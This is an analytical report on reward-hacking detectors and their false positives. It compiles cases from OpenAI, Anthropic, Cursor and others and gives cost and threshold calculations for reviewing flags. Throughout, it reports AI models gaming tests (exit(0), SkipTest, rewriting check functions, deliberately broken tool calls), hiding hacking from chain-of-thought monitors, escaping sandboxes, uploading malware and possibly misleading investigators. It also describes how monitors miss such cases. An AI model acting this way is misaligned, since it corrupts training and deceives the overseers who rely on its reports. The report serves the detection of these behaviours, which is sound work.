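*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI ran a detector while training what was then its most advanced model. The detector was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for signs that the agent being trained had hacked or skipped tests without writing working code. It read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In one transcript, the agent reasoned that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the task by making the function `verify` always return true.

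During the run, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment. One called exit(0) to end a task before all the tests had run. The other raised a SkipTest error, which made the testing software skip the tests. Both leave a recognisable string in the code, so OpenAI could count them afterwards with a text search and compare two versions of the detector.

| What the detector read | exit(0) hacks caught | SkipTest hacks caught | Average of the two | Flags that matched either hack |
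|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

For every 100 of these hacks, the version that read the reasoning caught about 95 and raised about 28 other flags. The version without it caught about 60 and raised about 14 other flags. Reading the reasoning therefore caught 35 more hacks but added 14 more flags to investigate. Some of those flags were correct, because the detector looked for any kind of cheating while the text search recognised only two kinds. At most about 23% of the flags raised with the reasoning were false alarms, not far above the 20% that Coverity aimed for.

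That figure depends on how common the hacks were. If repairs cut the two hacks from, say, 10% of rollouts to 1% and nothing else changed, the share of flags that match them would fall from 77% to about 23%. A detector that helps staff remove common hacks will therefore seem to get worse as those hacks become rarer.

OpenAI's staff fixed the bugs behind the two hacks, and the rate of each hack dropped quickly. They probably didn't need a detector to find these two. Researchers noticed exit(0) at the same time as the detector flagged it, and Baker and colleagues think they would soon have found SkipTest too. The detector was more valuable for hacks that worked on only a few problems, which a person reading a small sample would easily miss. In some environments, the agent decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. In others, it wrote its own copy of the data library pandas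 to replace the functions that checked its work.

OpenAI also tried adding the detector's verdict to the reward of a less advanced model. After enough training, that model still hacked, but its reasoning no longer mentioned it. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train hard against the chain of thought, even if this means a slightly less capable model. They add that fixing only the loopholes a detector finds might slowly favour hacks it can't find, though they had seen no evidence of this.

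This reason for limiting a detector's role would apply even if the detector had no false positives, because the model could still learn to hide from it, which would make the detector less useful.

### Anthropic's review of training environments

Anthropic discovered only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, tended to reward hack, and it has been building detection tools since. Liu and Hu (2026) compiled a history from 13 of Anthropic's model cards, the documents that accompany its releases, and describe how the company has repeatedly used its best current model to check the training of the next one. By spring 2026, Anthropic had gone from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training runs.

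Staff had to judge each flag themselves, but they fell behind and dismissed some correct flags as false positives. This is the clearest published case of beliefs about false positives weakening a reward hacking detector. Coverity's customers similarly dismissed complicated but real bugs as false positives.

Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers made these mistakes. They may have seen so many wrong flags that they expected the next one to be wrong too, or been too rushed to examine each flag properly. Some may have wanted to keep an environment in use. The company's planned remedies address more than one of these causes. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the detectors more precise. Stricter criteria alone would probably make each flag slower to check, when the team was already behind, but more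 precise detectors would reduce the number of flags to check.

The company has also acted on signs of hacking without waiting for a formal flag. It discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was writing notes to "the reviewer", a habit that had spread from environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned either habit. An unnecessary caveat in one answer is hardly a hack, so a detector that flagged every caveat would flag a lot of honest work.

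In the summer of 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier for its tests to detect attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic changed the classifier for use in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, a danger that also worried OpenAI. At the end of August, training in some environments was still delayed until the classifier could be improved, while others were waiting for a manual review. Anthropic does not say whether false positives were the problem with the classifier.

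An experiment helps explain why the company accepts such delays. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model only on hackable environments, using 80 real ones that its detectors or reviewers had identified. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as bad. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) quotes a further finding from the researchers, Qi and colleagues, that the hacking model looked as aligned as it had at the start on Anthropic's production audit and many of its standard alignment evaluations. If tests of the finished model can miss this kind of damage, failing to flag hacking during training has serious consequences. But training only on hackable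 environments is a much heavier exposure than including a few in an otherwise sound training mix.

Anthropic can also tolerate many false alarms when a model does the checking. It searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, for other cases of unauthorised access. A first scan looked for simple signs such as public web addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Fewer than one in a million of the escalated transcripts came from these incidents. A person reading one escalated transcript a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would have needed about 77 years to read them all.

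Reading a model's reasoning helped OpenAI a great deal in 2025, but it misled one group of Anthropic's detectors. Anthropic tested whether its new offline detectors, which read transcripts after the event, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the detector concluded from this reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Detectors that blocked actions live caught these behaviours reliably. A model's explanation can therefore lead a detector to clear real misconduct as well as harmless behaviour, so a developer who tries to reduce false positives by giving a detector more of the model's own account may miss real cases.

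### How discarded attempts became a loophole at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the work the model does for customers. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates and tests the model, and can release a new version about every five hours. Real users are harder to fool than an automatic grader, but each step in turning their reactions into rewards could contain a loophole.

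Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could never earn a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. On a task that the model solves 10% of the time, honest attempts average −0.8 points, while an attempt discarded because of a broken call isn't counted, so the model has an incentive to break the call. The discarded attempts would not have taught the model anything directly. But each failure made ordinary attempts at that kind of task less likely, which presumably made broken calls relatively more likely.

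A reward hacking detector could create the same loophole if developers drop the rollouts it flags. Suppose the detector wrongly flags solutions that contain a certain harmless kind of comment. The model could learn to add that comment to its solutions on tasks it usually fails, and so avoid the penalty for failing. False positives would then become more common as training continued, and would remove bad work from training as well as a few honest rollouts.

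Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. This was safe because software can check whether a tool call is valid, and nobody wants invalid ones. A flag for suspected hacking is rarely as certain, so penalising flagged rollouts is riskier than dropping them.

The second loophole was harder to define. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, so a detector that judged one conversation at a time would have struggled to tell evasive questions from legitimate ones. But the overall share of responses with edits fell steeply, and Cursor noticed this through its monitoring. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempted hack essentially becomes a bug report. Cursor fixed this one by changing the reward function,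 without having to decide which individual questions had been evasive.

### Four confirmed hacks in 4,352 transcripts

The most detailed description of an audit comes from a smaller developer, the Accio Team (2026). *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* describes how the team trained Occamy-1.0, a model that carries out multi-step office tasks. The audit first uses fixed rules to flag possible tampering with the environment or the grader. Comparisons between rollouts add other warning signs, such as a high reward for very little work. Every transcript is then reviewed in the context of its task, and any suspected hack gets an independent second review. The team checks the most serious judgements against the raw record of tool calls and the grader's evidence.

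The detector confirms a hack only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the grading. Cases with missing evidence stay "unknown" until a person reviews them, and confirmed cases are used to update the fixed rules. The team likewise investigates odd changes in the model's behaviour rather than intervening automatically.

In its latest audit, the team confirmed four hacks in 4,352 transcripts, or 0.09%. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would wrongly flag about 217 of the other 4,348 transcripts. Even if it caught all four hacks, 98% of its flags would be wrong. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, far below what the benchmarks discussed earlier can measure reliably.

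These figures are hypothetical because the team's account of the audit gives no error rate for its first-stage rules. The strict standard of proof may also keep the count of confirmed hacks low. Even if there were really 40 hacks, a detector with the same false positive rate would produce about 216 wrong flags, or 84% of all its flags.

All four hacks came from repeated attempts at the same task, so counting flags per task may make real hacks easier to find than reviewing each flag separately. Suppose the 4,352 transcripts were 16 attempts at each of 272 tasks, and false positives occurred at random in 5% of attempts. Only about two sound tasks would have four or more flags by chance. A reviewer could check those two tasks and the faulty one instead of reading all 221 flagged transcripts. This method wouldn't work with systematic false positives, because they also cluster by task. However,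 a task that keeps producing them may be ambiguous and worth repairing anyway.

The Accio Team concludes that, for a model of this size, hacking came mainly from faulty tasks and grading systems, not from deliberate deception. Four cases from one task are weak evidence for a general claim, but the team's other examples also support it. Some synthetic tasks required tools that did not work, so an agent could earn a reward by making up something plausible. Agents also recovered answers from grading files the system had exposed too early, or found the source dataset online.

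The team also found a risk in how developers choose training tasks. Developers often keep tasks that the model sometimes solves. If a task is impossible by legitimate means but an agent can get the answer by reading a service's database directly, occasional successes make the task look suitable. Training then reinforces the exploit. The team therefore applies its audits and access restrictions during data selection as well as training. Wrongly flagging a task during selection should do relatively little harm if plenty of other tasks are available.

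### A score of zero on a public benchmark

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, describes no human check before a detector's verdict takes effect. It tests finished agents, so its flags change the published score rather than what a model learns. A mistaken flag therefore harms the agent's developer.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a judge reads every attempt that passes the automatic tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The judge is the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5. It sees everything the tested agent did, along with the task, its tests and its reference solution. An attempt scores zero if the judge decides that the tested agent edited the tests, copied the reference solution or fetched the answer from the internet. The company introduced this rule in August 2026.

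Much of the judge's prompt describes what not to flag. The agent may install packages and read documentation. It may also search for the solution, provided it doesn't find it and then works out the answer itself. The judge can also answer that there is too little evidence to decide. These instructions should prevent some obvious false positives, but the methodology gives no error rate for the judge.

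On FrontierCode, a second benchmark, the company uses a rule-based scanner and a judge, Claude Opus 5.5. Some behavior that the scanner flags, such as fetching the upstream solution code, results in an immediate score of zero. Less conclusive cases, such as fetching files from a mirror of the repository, go to the judge, which decides whether the score stands.

Even a modest error rate would matter in a close ranking. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks with three attempts each, so one wrong flag lowers an agent's result by about 0.5 points. If an agent honestly passed 70% of attempts and the judge wrongly flagged 5% of those passes, its result would fall by 3.5 points. Because Terminal-Bench makes up a third of the overall index, the agent's index score would fall by about 1.2 points.

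The methodology describes no way to appeal a flag, but if a provider's safety system blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times before giving it a zero. The November 2026 version of Terminal-Bench also repaired tests that had rejected valid solutions, and Artificial Analysis used the repaired tests to rescore the saved output of earlier attempts. It could in principle use saved transcripts to re-examine disputed flags too.

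When Naboulsi cited the rule, Artificial Analysis had published no hacking rates. According to its current methodology, it reports the share of attempts that passed the tests but were given a zero for hacking. Readers can use this share to see how much the rule changes a result, but not to tell how many of those attempts actually hacked.

A correct flag can also lead to a misleading score. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that Cursor built to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made from real software bugs. The agent read the problem and the full transcript without seeing whether the attempt had passed. This audit produced the 63% figure given earlier for successes that relied on a known fix.

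When Cursor then removed the later history of the code and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If Cursor had instead given every flagged success a zero, the score would have fallen to about 32%. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the flagged tasks without looking up the answer, so zeros would have greatly understated its ability. Zeros might still be the right response if the aim is to discourage cheating.

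The drop in scores is some independent evidence that the auditor had found a real problem, since it came from closing off the routes the auditor had identified. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point. But the drop doesn't confirm the individual flags, and Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. For benchmarks built from old public bugs, sealing the environment also means nobody has to judge the agent's conduct, but it removes tools that agents use in real work.

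### What outsiders can learn about these detectors

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that built the detectors. An exception is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

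The review is about detecting dangerous behaviour in general, so it does not cover how often Anthropic's detectors flag honest training rollouts. It does give a reason to be cautious about developers' published evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access. They relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. A later agreement, for the investigation of the security incidents, gives METR access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

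The table sets out how the developers and Artificial Analysis describe their detectors.

| User | What the detector examines | What a flag leads to | Who checks it | Error figures given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 frontier run | Reasoning, actions and outputs | Repairs to the environment | Researchers | Caught 95% of two known hacks; at most about 23% of flags wrong |
| Anthropic, environment review | Environments before and during training | Removal until repaired, during the 2026 freeze | Human reviewers | None in the August 2026 post |
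| Cursor, Composer training | Patterns in the model's behaviour | Changes to the reward | Cursor's staff | None |
| Accio Team | Full transcripts | Further review and updated rules | Second review, with people for unclear cases | None in its account of the audit |
| Artificial Analysis | Transcript, task, tests and solution | A score of zero | No human check described | None |

The blank for Anthropic in the table applies only to the review of training environments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August and its risk report from April each have a section on evaluations of its offline detectors and another on using them during training.

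Publishing an error rate makes a detector's other results easier to interpret. Naboulsi describes a study in which Ren and colleagues examined models that reach correct answers to science problems by invalid shortcuts. Experts labelled 300 solutions without knowing the detector's verdicts, and the detector had missed 39% of the hacks they confirmed. Ren and colleagues could therefore tell readers to treat their reported hacking rates as lower bounds. If a developer published how often its detector flags honest work, outsiders could estimate how many of its flags were wrong.

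None of the accounts in the table reports that false positives delayed, narrowed or ended the use of a reward hacking detector. Anthropic comes closest, since its reviewers dismissed real faults as false positives and it now wants more precise detectors. But it responded by making flags harder to dismiss, which gave the detectors more influence. OpenAI did argue for a narrower role for detectors, but on the grounds that models learn to hide their reasoning.

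Companies' silence about false positives is not evidence that their detectors produce many or few. A company that abandoned a noisy detector would have little reason to announce it, and one whose detector rarely flagged honest work might not think to mention false positives.

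## What it costs to check flags, and how to set the threshold

Paying people to read every flag usually costs far more than running the detector. A developer who relies on human review should therefore set a higher threshold than one who lets software drop flagged rollouts, even if both use the same detector on the same run. AI companies publish few review times or error rates, so any estimate of these costs depends partly on assumptions.

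### The cost of one training run

The cost of using a detector on a training run has four parts:

total cost = rollouts × price per check + flags × cost of a review + wrong flags × value of the honest work lost + missed hacks × harm per miss

Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that GPT-5.4 can read a 10,000-token transcript for one cent. For human review, the closest figure comes from Tencent, where developers took about ten minutes to check a bug warning. Suppose a reward hacking flag takes as long to check and an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100. Suppose also that training drops each flagged rollout immediately, which wastes $1 of computing if the rollout was honest.

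The table applies these figures to 100,000 rollouts, 1% of which are hacks. The lower threshold uses the error rates from the earlier worked example, and the higher one uses assumed rates.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Correct flags | 900 | 700 |
| Wrong flags | 4,950 | 495 |
| Missed hacks | 100 | 300 |
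| Running the detector | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Human review | $97,500 | $19,900 |
| Honest work lost | $4,950 | $495 |
| Total, without harm from misses | $103,450 | $21,400 |

The lower threshold catches 200 more hacks and costs about $82,000 more, or $410 per extra hack, so it is worth using only if a missed hack does more than $410 of harm. At the lower threshold, 15% of all flags are real hacks, but only 4% of the added flags are, so a reviewer has to check about 23 added flags to find one more hack. A developer who looked only at the overall 15% would underestimate the cost of lowering the threshold.

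Without human review, each extra hack costs only about $22, nearly all of it in wasted rollouts. With review, cutting each check from ten minutes to three would lower the cost per extra hack from $410 to about $140. The detector's price matters more when transcripts are long. At the same price per token, reading 100,000 transcripts of a million tokens each would cost $100,000.

The harm from a missed hack is the hardest part to estimate, and it depends on how the developer uses the flags. If the aim is to repair faulty tasks, most of the value comes from the first time someone notices an exploit. Suppose a model uses one exploit 50 times. A detector that catches a random 10% of hacks has a 99.5% chance of flagging the exploit at least once, so a high threshold would be enough. But detectors often miss every instance of a particular exploit, and then repeated use doesn't make it easier to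 catch. If the aim is to keep hacks out of the training update, every missed hack does harm because it teaches the model to hack.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

A developer may instead start from the largest share of false alarms that reviewers will put up with. Write a for that share, and as before T for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. The false alarm share stays at or below a if

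F × (1 − b) ≤ a × (F × (1 − b) + T × b)

Moving the terms with F to one side gives

F ≤ T × b / (1 − b) × a / (1 − a)

Google's ceiling for unwanted warnings was 10%. If at most 10% of flags may be false, the base rate is 1% and the true positive rate is 90%, then the false positive rate can be at most 0.9 × 0.0101 × 0.111, or about 0.1%. The table gives the highest tolerable false positive rate for other cases, with the same true positive rate.

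| Base rate | At most half of flags wrong | At most 20% wrong | At most 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.5% |

Confirming that a detector meets such a standard takes many labelled honest transcripts. If a detector wrongly flags none of 1,000 honest transcripts, the true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest transcripts with no wrong flags.

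The base rate can also differ greatly between two sets of similar work. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in 1.8% of coding sessions from a public dataset, but in only 0.1% of those from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. If a detector had a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, 75% of its flags on the public sessions would be false alarms, compared with 98% on Transluce's own.

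A 10% limit makes sense for keeping reviewers' trust, but it is much stricter than needed to save time. With the earlier figures of eight hours lost per missed hack and ten minutes per check, checking flags saves time overall even when 97% of them are wrong.

### How security analysts handle false alarms

Some security teams work with false alarm shares that high. In a security operations centre, analysts check automated alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently gave false positives, and two disagreed. One respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

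The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them. Most of these alarms were probably what interviewees called "benign triggers" rather than false alarms. In a benign trigger, a tool correctly detects what it was built to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for what it found. For example, one tool reports outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep.

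Other alarms came from crude rules. One customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because it might catch a real attack.

A reward hacking detector that flags every edit to a test file has the same problem. Reviewers can quickly dismiss a harmless edit if they know the task allows it, but finding that out may take most of the ten minutes. Analysts in the security centres sometimes lacked the diagrams or logs they needed, and customers did not always tell them about network changes. One team investigated a surge of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had mentioned.

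Distrust has also limited what security tools are allowed to do automatically. In 2013, the retailer Target had a new $1.6 million system that detected the malicious software used to steal its customers' card data. Target's team in Bangalore passed on the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis did not act. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had turned this feature off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automatic responses because a false positive could disrupt the business. They recruited participants through senior managers, and most of the centres were in the security industry, so other teams may work differently.

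Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification.

Suppose reviewers of reward hacking flags are also right 83% of the time, whether or not a flag is real. With the lower threshold, they would confirm 747 of the 900 real hacks and about 842 of the 4,950 wrong flags. More than half of the flags they confirmed would be honest work. Twelve people are too few to give a precise error rate, but even fairly careful reviewers can confirm more wrong flags than real ones when most flags are wrong. Reducing the number of wrong flags before review therefore improves the final decisions and saves time.

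### A second detector before human review

A developer can screen every rollout with a cheap detector and send only its flags to a better one. Suppose the screening detector catches 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts. The confirming detector then keeps 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones.

| | Real hacks | Honest rollouts | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 1,000 | 99,000 | – |
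| Flagged by the screening detector | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
| Still flagged by the confirming detector | about 900 | 495 | 35% |

The confirming detector reduces the number of flags people have to read from 5,900 to about 1,400, which saves roughly 750 hours. It also misses another 48 hacks, so it saves about 16 hours of review for each additional hack missed. Running it on the 5,900 flagged transcripts would cost $59 at one cent per transcript. If the reviewers were again right 83% of the time, about 10% of the transcripts they confirmed as hacks would be honest work.

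These figures are optimistic if the two detectors make the same mistakes. The screening detector has already wrongly flagged every honest rollout that reaches the confirming detector, and these rollouts may be unusual in ways that lead another detector to flag them too. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary honest work might wrongly flag 60% of these. That would leave 2,970 wrong flags instead of 495 and raise the false alarm share to 77%. On the TRACE benchmark, the three best detectors all flagged the same 3.5% of honest transcripts. If that happened here, at least 3,465 wrong flags would remain even if all three checked every rollout. Developers should measure the confirming detector's error rate on honest rollouts that the screening detector has flagged.

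Two detectors are less likely to share mistakes if they look at different evidence, but this helps only if the evidence is informative. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic detector that flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Belenky and colleagues compared a detector that read whole transcripts with one that read only the task, commands and output. Of 167 hacks, the first caught 143 and the second caught 74, with 67 caught by both. Requiring both to agree would have missed more than half of the hacks the first detector caught. Accepting a flag from either would have caught seven more hacks than the first detector alone, but added 43 wrong flags.

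Several detectors can also judge the same transcript together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests too many models to read every transcript by hand. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI has three different language models score each transcript for cheating. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. If a model that finds no cheating counts as a zero, one model with a confidence of 10 cannot raise a flag alone, because the average would be only 3.3. Each model also receives information about the intended solution and lists the messages that support its verdict, which should make a human check quicker.

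### What it cost METR to investigate 1,300 transcripts

Checking takes much more work when investigators need to know what happened and why, as well as whether a transcript contains misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The news outlet Semafor estimated that the combined text was as long as about 10,000 novels. If all three had spent eight hours a day reading, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript.

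Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credits supplied by OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, or 30,000 times the one-cent estimate for a single short check. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of ordinary triage, because some of the credits went on other records and the agents did far more than return a yes or no. It is more useful for estimating the cost of investigating a serious case that triage has found.

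People still had to check the agents' work. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. One agent left out a large amount of data when making a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. METR did not notice some of these errors for some time and expects that others remain. It believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation without the agents in the time available.

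The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern. A second opinion from the same model can therefore repeat an error or make it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators, though they noticed no specific lies.

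METR could still check some conclusions with small random samples. To find out how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered, it tried to trace each of 100 random agent messages to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

### Reviewing tasks instead of single flags

When hacks are concentrated in a few tasks, as in the Accio Team's audit, sorting flags by task can save more time than adding a second detector. Suppose the 100,000 rollouts are 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and 20 faulty tasks produce all 1,000 hacks, 50 each. At the lower threshold, a faulty task gets about 47 flags and a sound one about five. If false positives are random, a sound task has only about a one in 7,000 chance of getting 15 or more.

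A reviewer could read five flagged transcripts from each task with at least 15 flags. That would be about 100 transcripts in 17 hours, instead of 5,850 in 975 hours. If a sound task reaches 15 flags because the detector flags some honest style, the reviewer will probably notice from those five transcripts.

Grouping flags by task fails when hacks are spread thinly. If each of the 1,000 tasks had one hack, the average number of flags per task would rise only from 5 to 5.85, and no task would stand out. A developer who reviews by task should also read a random sample of the remaining flags.

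Software can also group transcripts by similarity. Meerkat, built by Stein and colleagues, does this before an agent searches for violations, so that the agent can give less attention to groups that look harmless. In tests on sets of 10 to 100 transcripts with at most five hacks each, Meerkat improved detection consistently but modestly, because judges that read one transcript at a time already did fairly well. An agent that searched without the groups often failed.

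In 364 transcripts from the top-ranked entry on a public benchmark, Meerkat found that the entry's developer had given the agent answers in a file. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry that used the same model, its score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%.

### Estimating how common hacks are

A developer who only wants to know the base rate does not need to check every flag. The flag rate, the share of all rollouts that the detector flags, equals T × b + F × (1 − b). Solving for the base rate b gives the correction introduced earlier, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

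Suppose the detector flags 6.7% of rollouts. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimated base rate is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. The table shows how the estimate changes if the detector's real error rates differ.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.8% |
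| 90% | 7% | Below zero |

An error of ten percentage points in the true positive rate barely changes the estimate, but an error of one point in the false positive rate changes it by more than half. When hacks are rare, developers should therefore put most of their labelling effort into honest work.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error for such estimates that includes uncertainty in the detector's own error rates. With 1,000 labelled honest rollouts and 100 labelled hacks, the 2% estimate would have a margin of about 1.6 percentage points either way. Reducing this to half a point would take about 12,000 labelled honest rollouts. People could get the same precision without a detector by reading about 3,000 random rollouts. So Hall and Thompson's advice to use AI auditors to estimate the rate of misbehaviour works best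 when the developer already knows the false positive rate precisely.

Sampling flagged and unflagged rollouts separately is more efficient. Suppose the detector flags 6.7% of rollouts, and reviewers find 81 real hacks in 300 random flags and two in 1,000 random unflagged rollouts. The estimated hack rate is then 6.7% × 27% + 93.3% × 0.2%, or about 2%, with a margin of roughly 0.4 points. At ten minutes per rollout, this takes 217 hours. Reading all 6,700 flags would take 1,117 hours and wouldn't show how many hacks the detector missed. Sampling both groups also doesn't require a separate estimate of the false positive rate. But the reviewers have to be very accurate, because mistaking just 0.5% of the honest unflagged rollouts for hacks would raise the estimate from 2% to about 2.5%.

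Reusing old error rates is risky when comparing two models. Fiedler (2026) studied language models that judged whether answers were correct in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. One judge's T − F was 0.18 on biology answers from one model and 0.53 on those from another. In biology, assuming the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A mismatch in error rates distorts the result more when T − F is small.

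The same thing could happen after a developer repairs a set of tasks. Suppose 2% of rollouts are hacks both before and after the repair, but the new model writes in a style that raises the false positive rate from 5% to 6%. The flag rate would rise from 6.7% to about 7.7%, and a developer who still assumed a 5% false positive rate would estimate that 3.2% of rollouts were hacks. The repair would seem to have increased hacking, although only false alarms had increased.
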